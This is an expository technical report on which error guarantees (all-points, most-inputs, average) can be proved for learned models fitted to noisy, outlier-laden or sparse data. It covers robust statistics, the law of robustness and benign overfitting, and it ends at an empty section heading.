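# Guarantees for learned models fitted to noisy or sparse data: pointwise and distributional criteria

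## What can a guarantee about a learned model promise?

A learned model is a function that a computer program fits to examples, called the training data. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, with a label, such as the animal in the photograph or the diagnosis. People then use the model on inputs outside the training data, and a guarantee is a proved bound on how wrong it can be there. Real data make such bounds hard to obtain because some labels are wrong, some examples do not belong with the rest, and large regions of possible inputs contain no examples. How much anyone can still prove depends on whether the model has to be right at every input, at most inputs, or on average. The same model can do very well by one of these standards and badly by another.

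### Data, target and error

The usual set-up has two unknowns. The target function $f$ gives the correct answer at every input, and the data distribution $D$ determines how often each input occurs and which label comes with it. A training set $S$ consists of $n$ independent draws from $D$. Write $h_S$ for the model fitted to $S$, and $e_S(x)$ for its error at the input $x$. For numerical answers, this error is the distance between $h_S(x)$ and $f(x)$; for classes, it is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. A loss is a more general score of how bad a prediction is against a given label. When labels are unreliable, error measured against $f$ can differ from loss measured against the recorded labels. For example, if a clerk flips one label in five at random in a two-class problem, a model that agrees with $f$ everywhere has zero error but disagrees with about a fifth of the recorded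 labels.

Suppose a chemist times a reaction at fifty temperatures between 0 and 100 °C and fits a curve to the results. She sometimes stops the clock a second late. Such random errors in the labels, here the recorded times, are label noise. One flask held the wrong reagent and took an hour. That time was recorded correctly, but it is an outlier because it came from a different process. She also made no runs between 60 and 80 °C, so the data there are sparse. Even if every recorded time were correct, the curve in that gap would be guesswork. Repeating the run at 20 °C would help average out the noise there but would not fill the gap.

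In classification, label noise changes a label from one class to another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the input, so blurred photographs, for example, can get wrong labels more often than sharp ones. Instance-dependent noise is probably the most difficult for guarantees, because the wrong labels can cluster in one region of the input space.

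*Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) points out that $f$ could in principle take any value between data points, so a useful bound at an individual unseen input needs an assumption about $f$. A common one limits the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of distance in its input. If the reaction time changes by at most 3 seconds per degree, a correct time at 60 °C gives the time at 65 °C to within 15 seconds.

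### Where "for all", "for most" and "on average" can stand

Four things vary in a guarantee, and each takes its own quantifier.

With random label noise, an unlucky draw of the training set $S$ can consist almost entirely of wrong labels, so a useful bound rarely holds for every possible draw. Theorems instead hold with confidence $1-\delta$, meaning that the bound fails for at most a fraction $\delta$ of repeated draws. This is the "probably" in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which a learning rule with enough samples must come within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable mean loss with probability at least $1-\delta$.

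Guarantees also differ in which test inputs they cover. A bound can hold at every input in a region, for at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$, or only for the mean over $D$.

An input can also be perturbed by a small change, such as slightly altered pixels. The neighbourhood of $x$ is the set of inputs within a stated distance of it, written $x+v$ with $v$ in a set $V$. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to score a neighbourhood: its largest loss, the largest loss left after discarding the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, and its mean loss. For the second and third, the analyst has to choose a probability distribution over $V$.

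A guarantee can also be conditional on the label. If 5% of mail is spam, a filter that lets everything through is wrong on 5% of messages overall and on 100% of spam. Requiring a low error rate within every class rules that filter out. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) arranged eight notions of validity as the corners of a cube, according to whether the probability is conditional on the training set, the test input and the label. Arrows on the cube point from stronger notions to weaker ones. The cube does not include perturbations, which are covered in the literature on robustness.

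In the formulas below, $t$ is the tolerated error, $R$ is a region of inputs, and a subscript on $P$ or $E$ shows what is random.

| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| All inputs | $P_S[\,e_S(x)\le t \text{ for all } x \in R\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| One input $x_0$, chosen in advance | $P_S[\,e_S(x_0)\le t\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Most inputs | $P_S[\,P_x(e_S(x)\le t)\ge 1-\varepsilon\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Average over inputs | $P_S[\,E_x\, e_S(x)\le t\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
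| Training data and input drawn together | $P_{S,x}[\,e_S(x)\le t\,]\ge 1-\varepsilon$ |
| Most inputs, all perturbations | $P_S[\,P_{x,y}(h_S(x+v)=y \text{ for all } v\in V)\ge 1-\varepsilon\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Most inputs, most perturbations | $P_S[\,P_{x,y}(P_v(h_S(x+v)=y)\ge 1-\rho)\ge 1-\varepsilon\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |
| Most inputs within every class | $P_S[\,P_x(h_S(x)=y \mid y)\ge 1-\varepsilon \text{ for every } y\,]\ge 1-\delta$ |

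With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula for most inputs guarantees that at least 95% of training sets yield a model whose error stays within $t$ on 99% of inputs. When a single probability covers both the training data and the input, a few training sets may yield very inaccurate models, as long as the models from the other sets are accurate enough to compensate.

A guarantee that covers most inputs and all perturbations of them is easy to overrate. It bounds the adversarial risk, which is the probability that a random input has at least one misclassified point in its neighbourhood. The guarantee considers the worst case only over $V$, so the model can fail on an input that $D$ rarely produces without raising the adversarial risk much.

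### Two meanings of "pointwise"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "pointwise" for different guarantees. In statistics, a pointwise interval is a fixed-input guarantee, which holds at one input chosen in advance, with the probability taken over the training data. In much of machine learning, a pointwise requirement is an all-points guarantee, a bound that holds simultaneously at every input in a stated region.

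Korolev (2026), in *Estimating Semiparametric and Nonparametric Fixed Effects Panel Data Models with mgcv*, gives formulas for pointwise intervals and simultaneous bands around a fitted curve on a grid of inputs. The pointwise 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The simultaneous band uses a larger multiplier, found by simulation, that the largest standardised error on the grid exceeds only 5% of the time. If the errors at 50 grid points were independent, all 50 pointwise intervals would contain the true values with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 8%. Neighbouring errors on a smooth curve are strongly correlated, so the actual probability is higher, but how much higher depends on the fit. A cruder method, which works whatever the correlation, is to use a 99.9% interval at each point. Each interval then has a 0.1% chance of missing the true value, so the chance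 that any of the 50 misses is at most 5%.

A simultaneous guarantee implies a pointwise one, because a band that contains the whole curve contains each point of it. In simulations with survival curves, *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) found that simultaneous 95% bands covered each individual point well over 95% of the time. A guarantee for a fixed input no longer holds if someone looks at the fitted curve and picks the input that seems most doubtful, because the choice then depends on the training data.

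Boero and colleagues use "pointwise" to mean something slightly weaker than "at every input". Their constraints hold with probability one over the data distribution $D$, so they can fail on a set of inputs that has probability zero under $D$, even if that set is a whole region.

### Summaries of error, and the size of a region

The uniform error is the largest error over all inputs, $\sup_x e(x)$, which mathematicians call the sup norm. The average error is the mean, $E_x\,e(x)$, and it weights inputs by how often they occur. Between the two lie summaries of the tail. The quantile $q_\tau$ is the smallest value that at most a share $\tau$ of losses exceed; finance calls it value at risk. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the mean of the worst share $\tau$ of losses. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, define it as

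$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau q_u\,du .$$

At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks to zero it approaches the maximum (leaving aside exceptions of probability zero).

For example, if ten losses are seven zeros, 1, 2 and 7, their mean is 1 and their maximum is 7. The quantile $q_{0.2}$ is 1, since only two of the ten losses exceed it, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ is the mean of those two, 4.5. A quantile does not depend on how large the losses above it are, so replacing the 7 with 700 leaves $q_{0.2}$ at 1.

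The literature uses two conventions for the subscript in CVaR. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), for instance, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is the mean over the hardest 10% of tasks. In this report, the subscript is always the share averaged, so the same quantity is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$.

The covering number measures the size of a region of inputs by the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1. Ten of these fit along each axis of the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, so covering it takes $10^d$ balls, which is 100 in two dimensions and a million in six. Ordinary Euclidean distance requires more balls because round balls have to overlap. The construction in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017)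 uses about $(10\sqrt d)^d$ balls of the same radius, which is 160,000 in four dimensions, compared with 10,000 for cubes. With either distance, the number of balls grows at least exponentially in $d$.

Covering numbers connect a finite list of checks to a statement about every input. If balls of radius $r$ cover the region, the error is at most $t$ at the centre of each ball, and the error function has Lipschitz constant $K$, then the error is at most $t+Kr$ everywhere in the region.

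The fill distance measures how well the available data cover the input region. It is the largest distance from any input in the region to its nearest data point, or the radius of the biggest hole. On a circle of length 1, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) show in *Approximation of Functions* that the smallest possible fill distance for $n$ points is $1/(2n)$, which equal spacing achieves. Random points leave larger holes. For $n$ points scattered uniformly over the unit cube, *UVIP* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, bounds the fill distance by a constant times $\sqrt d\,(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. Because of the exponent $1/d$, this bound shrinks very slowly as $n$ grows in high dimensions.

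### Which criteria imply which

For one fixed model with non-negative losses, the summaries obey

$$q_\tau \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau \le \max, \qquad \text{mean} \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau \le \frac{\text{mean}}{\tau}.$$

A bound on the uniform error therefore bounds everything else, and a bound on CVaR bounds both the quantile and the mean. Löhr and colleagues also describe CVaR as the highest mean loss obtainable by reweighting the data so that no point has more than $1/\tau$ times its original weight, and the last inequality follows from this description. The ten losses above show that the inequality can hold with equality, since the worst three account for the entire sum and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.3}$ is $1/0.3$.

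A small mean also yields a statement about most inputs, through Markov's inequality. Inputs with a loss of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their share to the mean, so

$$P(\text{loss}\ge t)\le \frac{\text{mean}}{t}.$$

If the mean loss is 0.01, at most 10% of inputs can have a loss of 0.1 or more. Limiting the share of inputs with high loss bounds the mean only if the loss itself has an upper bound. If a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs has a loss above $t$ and no loss exceeds $B$, the mean is at most $t+\varepsilon B$. Without the bound $B$, a rare enormous loss can make the mean arbitrarily large.

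A small mean error does not guarantee a small maximum error. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the error is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 whose base has width $2w$. The mean error is $w$, the area of the triangle. As $w$ shrinks, the mean error goes to zero while the maximum error stays at 1. Trained networks show a milder form of this gap. Berner and colleagues fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of a single variable and measured an average error of 0.0028 and a maximum error of 0.19, almost seventy times as big. By Markov's inequality, errors that large can occupy no more than 1.5% of the interval, but we cannot tell from the average whether they exist or where they are.

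If the error function has a Lipschitz constant, its mean limits its maximum, because the error cannot rise steeply enough to form a spike that is both tall and narrow. On the same interval, an error function with Lipschitz constant $K$ and mean $m$ below $K/2$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2Km}$, which is 0.2 for $K=2$ and $m=0.01$. The bound is weaker in higher dimensions, where a spike of the same height and steepness takes up a far smaller share of the volume. Berner and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, the number of samples needed for accuracy at every input can grow exponentially with dimension.

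Similarly, robustness to all perturbations in a neighbourhood implies robustness to most of them, for any distribution over $V$, because the worst loss is at least as large as both the mean loss and the loss that remains after discarding a share $\rho$ of the perturbations.

When the training set is random, an all-points guarantee implies the fixed-input guarantee at each input in the region, with the same confidence. If a fixed-input guarantee holds at every input, averaging over inputs gives a failure rate of at most $\delta$ when training data and input are drawn together. A bound for most inputs gives a joint rate of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Converting a joint rate back into a guarantee for one training set weakens it. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) stresses that a joint rate is calculated over both draws, whereas a user has one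 training set. If the joint failure rate is 5%, Markov's inequality alone allows up to a 10% chance of drawing a training set whose model fails on at least half of all inputs. The joint rate also doesn't guarantee the same rate for a particular person. Vovk gives the example of a predictor, valid at the 5% level, that errs for 10% of men and for no women. Getting from such an overall rate to a guarantee for each individual is the main difficulty in conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of candidate labels.

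## Why can a smooth model not fit every noisy label or outlier?

A smooth model, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant, gives nearly the same output for two almost identical inputs. If their recorded labels are very different, the model must get at least one of them wrong, and a short calculation shows how large the error must be.

### Two close inputs with different labels

Let two training inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie at distance $r$, with labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let the model $h$ have Lipschitz constant $L$. By the triangle inequality,

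$$|y_1-y_2|\le |y_1-h(x_1)|+|h(x_1)-h(x_2)|+|h(x_2)-y_2| .$$

The middle term is at most $Lr$. The two misses therefore add up to at least $|y_1-y_2|-Lr$, and the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\max_i |y_i-h(x_i)|\ \ge\ \frac{|y_1-y_2|-Lr}{2}.$$

Suppose two inputs 0.01 apart have labels 0 and 1. A model with Lipschitz constant $L=1$ must miss at least one label by 0.495 or more. A model that outputs 0.5 everywhere misses both by 0.5, so the larger error can be reduced by at most 0.005. Fitting both labels exactly requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 100.

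In a larger training set, the worst pair alone determines how well a smooth model can do. Let $t$ be the largest value of the bound over all pairs, or zero if the bound is never positive. The function

$$h(x)=\min_j\,\big(y_j+t+L\lVert x-x_j\rVert\big)$$

has Lipschitz constant $L$ and comes within $t$ of every label. At $x_i$ it cannot exceed $y_i+t$, because $j=i$ is one of the choices in the minimum. It cannot fall below $y_i-t$ either, because $2t$ is at least $y_i-y_j-L\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$ for every $j$. So one bad pair can hold the best achievable worst miss at 0.495 even if a million other labels are perfect.

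The bound applies to errors against the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If one label in the pair is wrong, a good model should miss it. But if both are correct because the target jumps between the two inputs, the miss is a real error by the smooth model.

A similar limit applies in classification when a network must output the training label throughout a ball around each training input. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study this requirement in *The Cost of Robustness*. They define the separation of a data set as half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. If the radius of the balls exceeds the separation, two balls with different labels overlap and no function can satisfy the requirement. Because the separation is a minimum over pairs, a single flipped label among close neighbours can shrink it for the entire data set.

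Below that limit, meeting the requirement can take more parameters than plain memorisation. For $N$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, Kim and colleagues show that about $\sqrt N$ parameters (ignoring logarithms) are enough when the radius is at most $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ of the separation, which is no more than plain memorisation needs. When the radius is a fraction $s$ of the separation and $s$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, their construction uses about $Nd^2s^4$ parameters. If a flipped label halves the separation and the radius stays fixed, $s$ doubles, and in this range the construction uses about sixteen times as many parameters.

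### More data make the worst miss larger

Adding data to a bounded region forces some inputs closer together. If the unit square is divided into 100 equal squares, at least two of any 101 inputs fall in the same one, so they differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Among 10,001 inputs, two differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. One proof in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) uses the fact that either two inputs with conflicting labels are close together or there cannot be many inputs.

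Conflicting labels on nearby inputs are common even at modest noise rates. If labels in a two-class problem flip independently with probability 5%, two inputs of the same true class get different labels with probability $2\times0.05\times0.95$, or 9.5%. With 50 separate close pairs of this kind, the chance of no conflict is 0.7%.

Take $k$ inputs so close together that both the target and any smooth model are practically constant across them. Suppose each label is the true value plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The constant that minimizes the largest residual (the gap between output and recorded label) is the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest labels, and its largest residual is half the range of the labels. The table gives the average half-range, the standard error of the mean of the labels and, for the two-class problem with 5% flips, the probability $0.95^k$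 that all $k$ labels are right.

| Number of labels $k$ | Smallest possible worst residual | Standard error of the mean | All labels right at 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.03 | below $10^{-22}$ |

Going from 10 labels to 1,000 cuts the mean's error by a factor of ten, since that error shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, but it doubles the smallest possible worst-case error, which is half the range of the labels. More labels bring more extreme values, so the half-range grows slowly but without limit, roughly as $\sqrt{\log k}$. The mid-range, which minimizes the worst-case error, is also a poor estimate of the true value. At $k=1{,}000$ its standard error is about 0.25, eight times that of the mean.

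How well an all-points fit works depends on the tails of the noise. If the noise is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the half-range never exceeds 1, and the error of the mid-range shrinks as $1/k$, faster than the error of the mean. An all-points fit therefore works well when the errors have a hard limit, as rounding errors do.

Label flips have no such favourable case. At a 5% flip rate, the majority label among 20 neighbours is almost certainly right (it fails in about one in a hundred million neighbourhoods), but 64% of neighbourhoods contain at least one wrong label, and a model that is constant there cannot fit every label. Five per cent is not an extreme rate, since Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets are inaccurate or mislabelled. At that rate, all the labels are right in 51% of neighbourhoods with 20 labels and 3.5% of those with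 100. If the errors were clustered, more neighbourhoods would have no wrong labels, but others would have many more, possibly enough to make the majority label wrong.

When some recorded labels are wrong, a model that fits all of them cannot be the target. In *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, Jabbari, Holte and Zilles describe the usual alternative when labels are flipped at random, which is to choose the model that disagrees with the fewest labels and accept that some disagreements remain.

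### Outliers and the breakdown point

Gaussian noise pushes the worst residual up slowly. An outlier can push it up by any amount. Huber's contamination model, the standard description in robust statistics, assumes that each example comes from the process of interest $P_0$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon Q .$$

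$Q$ is unrestricted, so its examples may all lie on one side of the target, and averaging does not remove their effect. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the probability that a sample of 100 contains no outliers is 0.6%, the same as in the table.

Minimax fitting, or Chebyshev fitting, chooses the model whose largest training residual is smallest. Numerical analysts use it to approximate known functions by polynomials, where every data value is exact. On contaminated data it is close to the worst available choice, because the extreme points alone determine the fit. Ninety-nine zeros and a single 10 show this for a model that is just a constant:

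| Fit | Value | Largest residual | Value if the 10 becomes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Mid-range (minimax) | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Median | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The mid-range is best by the all-points criterion because its largest residual is half that of the others, but it is off by 5 at all hundred points.

*Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) defines the breakdown point, an idea taken from Hodges and Hampel, as the smallest share of contaminated data that can drive an estimate to arbitrarily large values. For the mean and the mid-range of $n$ values, a single bad point is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. For the median it is about 50%. No reasonable method can do better, because once more than half of the data are bad, the bad points can be mistaken for the good ones.

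The median's resistance does not carry over directly to fitting lines. The median is the constant that minimises the sum of absolute residuals, and a line can be fitted by the same rule. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to 99 points with label 0 and inputs spread between 0 and 1, plus one point with input 1,000 and label 1,000. The flat line leaves a residual of 1,000 at the outlier. The line with slope 1 passes through the outlier exactly, and its residuals at the other 99 points add up to only about 50. Minimising the sum therefore gives slope 1. Statisticians call a point with such an extreme input a leverage point. Rousseeuw notes that Huber-type estimators, which penalise large residuals less heavily than least squares does, have a breakdown point of zero for this reason.

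### Fits that leave out a share of the points

Rousseeuw's least median of squares fits the line with the smallest median squared residual. In the example, the flat line has zero residual at 99 of 100 points, so its median squared residual is zero and the method selects it wherever the outlier lies. The method's breakdown point is about 50%.

The median residual is the largest residual among the better-fitted half of the points, so least median of squares is a minimax (Chebyshev) fit to the half of the data that can be fitted most closely. This applies a probabilistic relaxation to the training set, since half of the points may violate the bound. The method is inefficient on clean Gaussian data, where its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for least squares.

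Trimmed fitting (least trimmed squares, in its best-known form) instead minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, say the smallest 90%, and ignores the rest. It recovers the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but the analyst has to choose the share to discard in advance. If the analyst discards 10% of the points but 12% are bad, the 2% left in can still ruin the fit.

Both methods leave out points with large residuals, and a rare but genuine point can have a large residual too. Suppose three of the chemist's fifty runs were above 95 °C, where the reagent breaks down and the reaction slows. A trimmed fit that leaves out 10% of the runs can drop those three along with the flask that held the wrong reagent. The remaining residuals will all be small, but the curve will be wrong above 95 °C. Likewise, a filter that is allowed to ignore 5% of its training messages can ignore all the spam in the earlier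 example.

No trimming rule can fix this from the data alone, because the contaminated distribution $P$ is the same whether $Q$ consists of mistakes or of a real minority. The contamination model defines $P_0$ as the target in both cases. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the sample, such as a laboratory notebook or a repeat of the suspicious run. The choice can also depend on the purpose. If the 99 zeros and the 10 are insurance claims, an insurer that charges the median of 0 collects nothing to pay the claim of 10. The mean of 0.1 is then the right figure, even though it is sensitive to the outlier.

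### The law of robustness

The two-label bound is weak in high dimensions because random inputs are seldom close together. Inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate have length close to 1 and lie about $\sqrt2$ apart when $d$ is large. If a typical pair has labels $+1$ and $-1$, fitting both exactly requires a Lipschitz constant of only $2/\sqrt2$, about 1.4. But Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with too few parameters still cannot fit such labels smoothly, a result they named the universal law of robustness.

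The theorem, as Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates it, covers $n$ independent examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between $-1$ and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$, the average variance of the label at a given input, must be positive. The model comes from a class with $p$ real parameters of bounded size, in which a small change to the parameters makes a small change to the function. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for every bounded function $h$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, some constant $c$ and every $s\ge0$,

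$$P\big(|h(x)-E\,h|\ge s\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d s^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

In words, a smooth function of such inputs is nearly constant, typically within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its mean. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere or cube qualify, with suitable scaling. Then with high probability, every model $h$ in the class with

$$\frac1n\sum_i (h(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\gamma$$

has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\gamma\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas fitting below the noise level at all takes about $n$ under the same assumptions. (Kim and colleagues can manage with $\sqrt N$ because they put no bound on the weights.) For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is 47 million. A model with a million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 7, leaving aside $\gamma$, constants and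 logarithms.

The proof has three steps. Write each label as $y_i=f(x_i)+z_i$, where $f$ is the target and $z_i$ is noise with mean zero. The training error is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(h(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(h(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is close to $\sigma^2$ and the last cannot be negative. So the training error can fall below $\sigma^2-\gamma$ only if the average of $z_i(h(x_i)-f(x_i))$ is at least about $\gamma/2$. The average of $z_i f(x_i)$ is nearly zero, so the fitted model $h$ must correlate with the noise.

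By isoperimetry, a single function $h$ chosen before the data are drawn varies by only about $L\sqrt{c/d}$ around its mean. Its correlation with the noise, averaged over $n$ independent noise terms, is typically of size $L\sqrt{c/(nd)}$. The probability that this correlation reaches order $\gamma$ is at most about $\exp(-a\,nd\gamma^2/(cL^2))$ for some constant $a$.

The fitted model depends on the data, so the last step must hold for every function in the class at once. A grid of parameter settings approximates the whole class, and the number of grid points is exponential in $p$, up to a logarithm in the exponent. Summing the probability of matching the noise over all grid points gives a negligible total unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd\gamma^2/p$. More parameters help because they give the class more chances to contain a smooth function that happens to match the noise.

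The law's assumption concerns average training error, so the law applies long before a model fits every point. It does not constrain a model whose training error stops at the noise level. For example, the target function has a training error of about $\sigma^2$ and can be arbitrarily smooth.

The theorem also describes scaling and is a poor source of actual numbers, because Peter works out explicit constants without trying to optimise them. The lower bound includes a factor of $1/512$, and with $\gamma=0.1$ and 95% confidence the theorem applies only when there are at least about 2.4 million examples.

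### What later work added and disputed

The most direct challenge, from Wu and colleagues, concerns the factor $d$. They drop isoperimetry, which real data may not satisfy, and prove a weaker lower bound of order $\gamma\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution on a bounded region. They argue that about $n$ parameters may therefore be enough for smooth fitting, and point out that models with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images for which $nd$ is about 150 million. This is suggestive evidence at best, because a weaker lower bound does not show that such a smooth model exists, and robustness to small pixel changes is a weaker property than a bounded Lipschitz constant everywhere. The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness* that if images lie near a surface of low dimension, that lower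 dimension can replace $d$.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for models of any size. In three or more dimensions, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of order $\gamma n^{1/d}$, because even the class of all $L$-Lipschitz functions can match random labels only to a degree of about $L/n^{1/d}$. The factor $n^{1/d}$ is 100 for a million points in three dimensions but only 1.01 for the 60,000 images, so the bound matters only when data are very dense for their dimension. In such cases, they suggest shrinking the training set or padding the inputs with extra variables. That advice makes sense only if the model has to fit the noise. Extra data improves a model fitted only down to the noise level, just as it improves the mean in the table of Gaussian labels.

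The bound on parameter size also matters. Before the universal law, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that any two-layer network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. Bubeck and Sellke gave a counterexample to the corresponding statement for three-layer networks with unbounded weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the two-layer conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. A grid over unbounded weights would be infinite, so the proof uses a grid over the functions themselves. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane, kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change slope by more than $2L$ at a kink. The conjecture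 remains largely open for smooth activations, which have no kinks.

Peter relaxes other assumptions one at a time. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds for inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided $n$ is large enough relative to $p$, and for inputs that form a Markov chain rather than being drawn independently. For a mixture of different populations, the average of their isoperimetry constants can replace the worst one.

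Having enough parameters does not make a model smooth. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) compares two simplified kinds of network by how strongly the output at a test input responds to a small relative change in that input. In random-features models, which train only the last layer, this sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$ for a wide class of activations, however many parameters the model has. In neural tangent kernel models, which are networks linearised around their starting weights, an activation function symmetric about zero reduces the sensitivity to order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, matching the universal law of robustness.

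The Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure of smoothness for a classifier, because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and dividing all scores by 1,000 divides the constant by 1,000 without changing any prediction. Von Berg and colleagues instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, they show that if a classifier from a finite class fits the training data with error below the noise level, this average distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. Here $p\ge n$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class and takes the place of the parameter count. When $p$ is close to $n$, the bound is about $1/\sqrt d$. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with network width. Because the distance is an average, some inputs can still lie very close to the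 boundary when it is large.

A smooth model that does fit below the noise level will look more robust on its training data than it is. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, score a model by its worst squared error within distance $r$ of each input. They show that the mean of this score on new data exceeds its mean on the training data by at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma}+Lr\big)^2 .$$

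With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\gamma=0.16$ and $Lr=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. This gap arises because the model's error at each training input is artificially low and smoothness keeps the worst error nearby close to it, while no model can have an error below $\sigma^2$ on new noisy labels.

A rough model can still predict well. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) reviews models that fit every noisy label through a spiky component, which reduces their average accuracy only slightly.

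## What happens near a wrong label that a model has fitted?

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs. This is possible because a model that fits a wrong label has to be wrong only at that input and, if its output varies continuously, in some small region around it. Such a region hardly changes the average error. The region matters much more when someone can choose the input, because a slight change may move a correctly classified input into it.

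### Fitting every label and still predicting well

A weighted version of nearest-neighbour prediction shows how this works. In Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, the prediction at $x$ is an average over the labels of its $k$ nearest training inputs,

$$\hat h(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^k w_i},\qquad w_i=t_i^{-a},$$

where $t_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour divided by the distance to neighbour $k+1$, and $a$ lies between 0 and $d/2$. As $x$ approaches a training input, the weight of that input grows without limit, so the prediction approaches its label. The rule therefore fits every label exactly. A short distance away the weight is moderate again, and the rule averages out noise like any other neighbour method.

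In this example, the inputs lie in the plane, with $k=10$ and $a=1/2$. Nine neighbours have the correct label 0 and lie at relative distance 0.64, so each has weight 1.25 and their weights total 11.25. The tenth has the wrong label 1. The weighted average exceeds 1/2 only if the tenth neighbour's weight is more than 11.25, which requires a relative distance below 0.0079. The wrong label therefore determines the outcome in about 1/16,000 of the neighbourhood's area.

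Belkin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this rule goes to zero as data accumulate. For a target with a finite Lipschitz constant, the error shrinks as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, and no method has a better rate, whether or not it fits the noise.

The region around a wrong label also takes up a smaller share of the space in higher dimensions. A simplex is the $d$-dimensional version of a triangle, with $d+1$ corners. Suppose the corners are training inputs and one has a wrong label. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong in about $1/d$ of the simplex. Linear interpolation between the corners is wrong in a half-size copy of the simplex, which has $1/2^d$ of its volume. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about 10% and 0.1%.

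Bartlett and colleagues describe a similar split in high-dimensional linear regression, where the model uses a few high-variance directions in the data to predict and many low-variance directions to fit the noise. But overfitting is not always this harmless. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, report that a ResNet, a standard image network, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

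### Small regions that end up everywhere

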